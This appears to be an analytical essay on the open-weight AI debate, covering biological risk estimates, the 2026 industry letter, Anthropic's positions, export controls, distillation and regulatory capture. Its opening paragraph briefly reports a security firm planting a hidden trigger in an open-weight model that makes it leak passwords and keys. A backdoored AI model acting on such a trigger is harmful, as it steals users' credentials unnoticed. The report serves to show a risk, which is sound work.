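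These are strong arguments, but outside scrutiny works less well for models than for ordinary software, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a trigger in one of Alibaba's open-weight models that made the model hand over passwords and keys, and warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice".

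### Why biology is different

An open-source supporter commenting on 1a3orn's essay conceded that AI will increasingly help people make biological weapons, but pointed out that electric lighting and paper help them too. Another commenter replied that we should ask whether a model helps attackers more than it helps defenders. That question is central to the asymmetry argument, which holds that giving everyone the same tool makes us less safe wherever attack is easier than defence.

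Attackers have an advantage in computer security because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. But defenders can examine their own systems before anyone attacks, and they can copy a patch to millions of machines almost for free.

People can't install a fix for a virus the way they install a software update. Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine within days after the virus's genetic sequence became public in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, and a better model for designing vaccines wouldn't have saved much of it. So 1a3orn's second condition also applies to defenders. If information isn't the main thing attackers lack, it probably isn't the main thing vaccine makers lack either, and a model that provides information to everyone may not do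 much to help them keep up with a contagious virus, which copies itself.

*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* tries to put a number on the danger. It considers future open-weight models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and compares them with a world that has only well-guarded closed models. The estimate is about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like covid, which it says killed around 30 million people. It puts the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be

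30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

so reaching 100,000 takes an added chance of about 0.33%, or some allowance for worse pandemics. The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain, since it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. Nobody knows that number, and changing it by a factor of ten would change the answer by about as much.

Even a correct estimate of marginal risk wouldn't settle whether to publish a model's weights, because open models also have benefits, which the test that Kapoor and colleagues propose doesn't weigh. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If open-weight models prevented 1% of those deaths, they would offset 100,000 pandemic deaths a year. But the benefits must be marginal too, so a cure that researchers would have found just as quickly with a closed model doesn't count in favour of open weights.

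Defenders can also focus on the steps of an attack that a chatbot can't carry out. Companies that make DNA can check what their customers order, and this works just as well whether the customer used an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND recommends several layers of defence, including such screening, and that Britain is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity. Restricting large language models would still leave some gaps, because small specialised models can already design viruses that infect bacteria, and Transformer reports that most biological design tools are open source and have no guardrails.

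The asymmetry argument is convincing about biology if a model can turn many amateurs into capable attackers. The evidence doesn't show that any open-weight model can do this yet, but it supports testing each new model before publication, because a developer can delay publication but can't undo it.

### Which observations would count

A laboratory trial with current models would be the most useful evidence. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. If novices did no better with unguarded models than with the internet, the result would favour publishing models of similar ability. A doubling would favour withholding them, especially if a third group using a closed model with its normal safeguards did no better than the internet group. If the third group did as well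 as the people using unguarded models, little case would remain against open weights in particular.

Tests of DNA suppliers would also help. If researchers placed disguised orders for dangerous sequences and the suppliers caught nearly all of them, it would matter less what a chatbot can explain.

We can test the warnings about hacking when an open-weight model catches up with Mythos Preview. A rise in successful attacks by people with little skill who use open-weight models would support the warnings. Howard's view would gain support if successful attacks didn't rise, or if small companies without access to the best closed models used open ones to stop attacks. Investigators would have to find out which model the attackers used, which is hard when it runs on a private machine.

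Years without a disaster are much weaker evidence about biological risk. If open models added a 0.33% chance of a pandemic each year, there would still be about a 97% chance of a decade without a pandemic caused by them.

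## Whether safety arguments serve as commercial cover

Some of the people who warn about open-weight models are executives whose companies lose customers to them. In October 2023 two prominent computer scientists linked the warnings to this commercial interest. Yann LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were lobbying for regulatory capture, and that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. The same week Andrew Ng, who runs a fund that invests in AI startups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open source.

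At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, JD Vance, the American vice-president, said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. That October, after Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei responded that Anthropic had no interest in harming startups because they were among its most important customers. This is a good argument about startups that buy models, but it doesn't address startups that build their own.

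These critics don't all make the same accusation:

- Insincerity: the companies know that the danger is small and exaggerate it. Ng comes closest to saying this.
- Bias: the executives really are afraid, but their interests affect which dangers they notice and which remedies they prefer.
- Effect: the rules they want would help incumbents, whatever anyone believes. Vance's question is mainly about this.

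Many later critics settle on bias. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow down and was about to sell shares to the public. Writing about an earlier essay of Amodei's, Quartz allowed that the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated its chatbot on the same day. (A company that ships updates as often as Anthropic does would have trouble finding a day without one.)

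### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested people can end up supporting the same rule. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because the legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists supplied a moral argument that politicians could repeat in public, so the bootleggers didn't need to make one.

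Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm invests in AI startups, applied this comparison to AI in June 2023. He described the Baptists as people who truly believe that AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers as executives who would profit from barriers to entry. The comparison is useful, but an AI executive can be both at once. Amodei could believe what he says about pathogens and still own billions of dollars' worth of shares in a company that gains when its rivals can't publish their models.

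As with Stigler's truck limits, the details of the Sunday laws matter. The laws did nothing about the bootleggers' own sales, which a law concerned only with drinking would also have targeted. A provision in an AI proposal that helps the company proposing it and does nothing for the stated purpose is a reason to suspect the company's motives.

A bad motive doesn't refute an argument. A bootlegger who says that alcohol damages the liver is right, and anyone can check by reading the medical research. Motive matters when we have to take somebody's word for something. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new open-weight model is dangerous, and a company that has tested it privately says that it is. If the company would say so 90% of the time when the model is dangerous and 10% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises to

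0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If the company competes with the model's developer and would raise a false alarm 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 27%. The company's warning is still evidence, but much weaker. If the company publishes its test and independent testers get the same result, its motive hardly matters.

### Two letters in one week

The largest public fight about motives began in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the open-weight model shocked Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Government testers later found a wide gap in performance. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.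 Some officials reportedly wanted to limit the use of Chinese open models. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to them a year earlier.

American companies that depend on such models objected quickly. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary on behalf of 179 startups. AI Central reports that the association presented access to foreign open-weight models as a matter of commercial survival, because the startups needed cheaper alternatives to the leading closed models.

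The same day, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two rival companies were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. OpenAI hadn't explained how the framework would treat open models.

Two days later 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend, but Anthropic never signed. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 names by 3 August.

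### What the letter says

The letter first argues on commercial grounds that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and save customers from depending on a single supplier. It then turns to safety, conceding that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

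The document asks the government to provide cheaper access to computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It doesn't specify when a restriction would stop being premature. It also doesn't reject testing before release or commit any signatory to publishing a model. OpenAI and Google could therefore sign it without changing how they sell their best models.

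The letter devotes a separate paragraph to distillation, which surprised Willison (2026, *Open letters about AI development*). It defends the technique as a common way to improve and check models. It treats "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a separate problem that calls for targeted legal and commercial remedies.

The letter discusses cybersecurity, where giving everyone the same tools may well help defenders, but never mentions biology, where this is much less likely. Someone who cared only about safety would have had to address pathogens. The omission doesn't prove that the signatories are insincere, because lobbying letters generally leave out the other side's best argument, but it does make the letter weak evidence that they have weighed the risks.

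### The company that didn't sign

Critics read a great deal into Anthropic's absence from the letter. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* collected some of their reactions. Sacks wrote that the company wouldn't stop until it had "kneecapped" open source. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, thought open weights competed with Anthropic's commercial strategy. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese developer of open models, found the missing names more interesting than the ones on the letter.

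Amodei's disagreement with parts of the letter, which he stated on 27 July, is a more natural explanation for Anthropic's refusal to sign than a campaign of deception. Signing would have had almost no downside for Anthropic, which could have gone on lobbying in private. OpenAI did sign, in the same week as reports of its warnings to policymakers. By refusing, Anthropic attracted the suspicion that a company with something to hide would want to avoid.

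In that reply, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, particularly in biology, and wanted tests to settle the question.

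The exception for dangerous capabilities could turn out to be large. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by a blogger who belongs to the AI safety movement, calls Amodei's statement ambiguous. It points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei didn't say what should happen then. If he means that nobody may publish such models, he would forbid the most capable open-weight models even though he doesn't oppose open weights as a category.

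### Who would pay

Amodei's reply proposes tighter export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Officials and legislators have discussed a softer measure, which is to warn American businesses about Chinese models without banning them. All four could affect open models, though none is a ban:

| Measure | How it would affect open models | Who would pay | Who would gain |
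|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chinese developers would publish weaker models | Chinese developers, chip makers, users of Chinese models | American developers, closed and open |
| Action against distillation | Developers would lose a cheap way to catch up | Anyone who trains on another model's answers | Companies whose models others copy |
| Mandatory testing | A model that failed could not be published legally | Every developer above the capability threshold | The public, if the tests work; developers of closed models, whose safeguards help them pass |
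| Official warnings | Businesses would avoid models that remain legal | Firms that rely on cheap Chinese models | American developers, closed and open |

Amodei's main argument for chip controls is that an authoritarian government might build a more powerful model than the United States has and use it for war or repression. He sees this danger whether or not the public could download the model. Because China makes few advanced chips itself, he thinks cutting off its supply is the most direct way to keep it from building such a model. By November he also wanted to stop people in China from renting computing power in foreign data centres, according to InfoCom.

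Anthropic would gain if export controls on chips weakened its Chinese competitors. It could also gain as a buyer, since chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to others. But the controls do serve their stated purpose, and Amodei argued for them in January 2025, before Chinese models had taken many of Anthropic's customers. Supporting them also puts Anthropic in conflict with Nvidia, which it depends on for chips.

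The safety argument is weakest for distillation. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt (2026), questions why it's on Amodei's list. He argues that if every capable model has to pass a safety test, a dangerous one will fail no matter how its developer trained it. He concludes that the crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and would only hurt cheaper competitors.

Masnick is right about the danger from criminals who download a model but wrong about a hostile government, because no American test would cover a model that China trained in secret for its army. Distillation could help China build such a model, so Amodei has a reason to restrict distillation even if every published model gets tested.

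But Amodei weakens that reason himself. He fears a government with a more powerful model than the United States has, but he says that distillation can't produce one and can only bring China to within a few months of the American frontier. His argument therefore also has to show that a narrow American lead is dangerous, for example because it leaves American companies less time to be careful. He does connect China's progress to the pace of American development in his November essay. This argument is plausible but less direct than the case for chip controls, and it also justifies the measure that would help Anthropic most.

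The case against Moonshot also has problems. Several people told Masnick they didn't see how Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5, because the model had been available only briefly and was offline for part of that time. Moonshot might have used other Claude models, but that would be a different accusation.

Masnick also points out that Anthropic trained its models on other people's writing. It agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The case is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also suggests a reasonable rule. A federal judge had held that training on books was lawful but acquiring pirated copies was not. By analogy, the law could punish companies that open thousands of fake accounts to copy a model, without punishing anyone merely for training on a model's answers. That rule would be compatible with both the letter and Amodei's reply. A broader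 ban would mostly protect established companies, and it might also catch innocent developers, since it's hard to prove that a model wasn't trained on another model's answers.

Mandatory testing would also apply to Anthropic, which makes it more balanced than it first appears. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted such tests, so his proposal wasn't a response to Kimi K3. Masnick worries that compulsory tests could become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei would address much of that concern by exempting less capable models, including those of most startups and academics.

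The exemption wouldn't help a startup whose whole business is publishing very capable models. A closed model could pass because of its filters, while testers would have to assume that users will remove an open model's safeguards. If open models really are more dangerous for that reason, treating them more strictly is a result of safety concerns rather than a pretext. Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global to be effective. Until China agrees, the rule would bind American publishers of open weights but not Moonshot, which is close to the opposite of what officials in Washington want.

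Official warnings could have a large effect without any new law. In July Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios noted that there were no detailed American standards yet. Cotton (2026), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee to the Commerce Secretary, expresses concern about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. After reading statements like these, a bank's lawyers may tell its engineers to use something else without waiting for a ban, which would leave the Chinese developer with no decision to appeal.

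A warning can be justified if it tells customers about a specific defect, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model reveal passwords. A general warning about Chinese models does little for safety, since criminals don't follow procurement advice. Amodei made the same point about bans, writing that forbidding American businesses to use these models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping bad actors. This is the strongest evidence of sincerity in his reply, because he argued against the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly.

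### Who gains from openness

Nvidia sells chips to people who train and run AI models, so it benefits when more people can do so. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open-weight models could increase Nvidia's sales, and that the letter Nvidia led never mentions China or Moonshot. Nvidia would do worse with three big closed laboratories than with thousands of companies running their own models, even if both groups used the same amount of computing power, because large buyers can bargain over prices, and Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

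Many other signatories have similar interests:

- Cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Together AI earn money when customers rent machines to run open models.
- Palantir sells software that works with other companies' models. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, had been attacking the prices of closed models since 1 July, and AI Central reports that it announced an expanded partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies.
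- Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that would like cheap models. Both signed, and so did the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group that launched with them as partners. The number of names therefore overstates the number of independent opinions.

By the standard that critics apply to Anthropic, these companies' beliefs about safety are also convenient. Nvidia may sincerely believe that openness is among the best routes to secure AI, but it would have a commercial reason to say so even if it didn't. We should discount its word as much as we discount Anthropic's on the dangers of open weights, and rely on the laboratory trials and hacking tests instead.

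Some signatories have interests on both sides. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%. These stakes were worth about $190 billion and $170 billion by the end of November, when Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.3 trillion. Amazon and Google signed a letter that could reduce the value of those holdings, but both also rent out computers for running open models, so we can infer little about what they believe from their signatures.

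Openness has served as a business tactic before. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Elon Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building powerful AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its dispute with Musk. The email is awkward for both camps because Sutskever privately gave danger as a reason for secrecy, years before OpenAI had a product to protect, and gave a business reason for openness.

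### Telling sincerity from pretext

Private documents are the best evidence of insincerity. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", and papers like that one eventually showed that the industry knew more about the harm from smoking than it admitted. No comparable document from an AI company has become public. Without one, we have to look for behaviour that sincerity and pretext would predict differently:

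| Question | A sincere company | A company using a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| When did the warnings start? | Before it had a product to protect | After rivals threatened its sales |
| Does it accept costs that rivals don't share? | Sometimes | Only if the publicity is worth more |
| Whom would its rules bind? | Itself as well as others | Mostly its rivals |
| What does it do when a restriction hits its own models? | Accepts the restriction if the danger seems real | Finds that the danger was small after all |

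A biased company would behave like a sincere one on some of these questions and like a cynical one on others.

Amodei was writing about AI risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, and three of the company's founders had worked on OpenAI's announcement about withholding GPT-2. This is good evidence that their warnings were sincere, but weaker evidence that they are unbiased, because a person can acquire a commercial interest later and adjust the policies he proposes to suit it.

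Some proposed tests can't distinguish sincere safety concerns from commercial motives. On the day Amodei published his first essay about slowing down, Gold (2026) asked him in *An open letter to Dario* to prove his sincerity by supporting a law requiring open weights for every AI model offered to the public. Gold expected this to slow the industry down at great cost to Anthropic. But someone who sincerely believes that capable open-weight models are dangerous would reject the law, as would someone who only wants to protect his sales, so Amodei's refusal wouldn't reveal his motive. Asking him to support a heavy tax on all frontier training would be a better test, because the tax would cost Anthropic money without requiring it to do something it considers dangerous.

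### A delay and a stock market listing

On 30 November, Anthropic provided some evidence of what it would give up for safety. Amodei announced that he had postponed the initial training of its next model, due to begin that month, by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

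Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". We can make a rough guess at the cost. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion. If a six-week delay pushed back all growth of this kind by six weeks, the annualised figure would be about $14 billion lower than otherwise, and the company would lose about

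$14 billion / 12 ≈ $1.2 billion

for each month that it stayed behind. The true cost is probably lower, because the existing models keep attracting customers.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That is about $90 billion of market value, or some 75 months of the loss estimated above. A single morning's price doesn't reveal why people bought, and Amodei couldn't have counted on the rise. But the rise shows that a safety announcement can be good for a company's share price, which makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appeared.

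The timing weakens it a little more. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised more than $107 billion, so it had plenty of money when it announced the delay. Announcing it shortly before the sale would have put more at risk. On the other hand, moving over 100 engineers away from building models is a lot to give up for good publicity. thezvi fairly describes Anthropic as sometimes doing the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes not. The hidden limits on Fable 5 are a case where it didn't.

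The listing gave the founders a very large interest in the company's success. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stake at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, or little more than 1% of what they owned. Amodei has written that all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, they will have less personal reason to distort the truth. They might still distort it to help the company, because they consider its success important for the world, and a mission can bias people at least as much as money can.

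### When the government restricted Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't easily check the nationality of everyone on a shared online service, so it switched both models off worldwide for nearly three weeks. The Next Web describes the order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips.

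Anthropic called the order disproportionate, said the capability in question was already widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that the precedent could stop all frontier companies from releasing new models. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders.

In June Anthropic said that restricting one model doesn't remove a capability that others already offer. The Next Web points out that this sounds a lot like the argument for open weights, and defenders of Kimi K3 said much the same in July. A cynic would expect a company to start citing marginal risk just when the government restricts its own product.

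Anthropic can answer that it wanted to keep selling a model it could monitor and withdraw, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so its availability wouldn't justify publishing an equally capable model without any. This position is consistent, although The Next Web also calls it "extremely convenient". A fair test will come when Anthropic objects to an open-weight model that adds little to what attackers can already download. If it accepts marginal risk as a defence only for its own models, the charge of bias will be much stronger.

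The order is a bigger problem for the theory that Anthropic spreads fear to sell its products, because officials who believed in the danger took its best model off the market. The U.S. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) complained in August that the administration's unpredictable approach was giving companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Dawn reports that customers became more interested in open models after the shutdown, and that China's Zhipu AI released a strong one, GLM-5.2, around the same time.

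Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Most of that period came before the order, so low prices probably explain more of the decline than fear of another shutdown does. Still, Anthropic learned from the episode that alarming the government can be very bad for business. If the company had used danger purely as a sales pitch, it would have had good reason to stop. But in November Amodei asked Congress for a power to block models, including his own.

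### Following the money

Political donations don't fit the claim that the AI industry is buying safety rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife. The group's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

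Early in the midterm campaign, the side opposed to strict rules had far more money. The donations show what the donors wanted, but not what they believed about the danger. Brockman's money counts against the idea that OpenAI's leaders see strict regulation as a way to shut out competitors. Anthropic's donation fits sincerity and pretext equally well, since $20 million would be a small price for either a safer world or a protected market.

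Some critics argue that charitable funding keeps AI safety groups from being independent. Hot Air calls the AI safety industry "a creature of Amodei and his associates" and predicts that the outside auditors he wants would be people his circle has funded. The foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy has paid for much of the field, and it does have ties to Anthropic. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Its former co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

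These ties justify strict conflict-of-interest rules for anyone who audits Anthropic. They don't show that Anthropic controls the safety movement, and the movement's conduct in November suggests it doesn't, since groups under Anthropic's direction would be unlikely to attack it in the week of its listing. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from the same foundation, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's headquarters and called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

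Most safety groups have not campaigned against open weights either. Astral Codex Ten says that they have stayed quietly neutral, and that the few whose proposals would make open weights impossible describe this as collateral damage. The blogger is a member of the movement and admits that he may have missed some groups. He thinks advocates should say openly when a policy they support would harm open models. That would make his claim easier to check, and it would give critics a stated harm to argue about and less reason to speculate about motives.

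### What experts meant by capture

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that companies would cause regulation to be absent, weak, or too focused on some goals at the expense of others. The last of these worries resembles Sacks's accusation, but the first two are closer to its opposite.

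Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence, which means getting officials to focus on some problems and neglect others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the control of information. A company can do all of this even if its employees are sincere. If the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, officials will hear more about the dangers those people think about than about prices or market power.

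The study records opinions and doesn't measure how much influence companies had. Its 17 interviewees were chosen for their expertise and may share assumptions that other observers would dispute. The interviews also took place before the fights of 2025 and 2026. But they raise a possibility often overlooked in the argument about open models, that a company can use the language of safety to obtain weak rules as well as strict ones. It could get weak rules by supporting a mild federal law that replaces tougher state laws. Safety advocates suspected Anthropic of roughly that when they read its draft bill in October.
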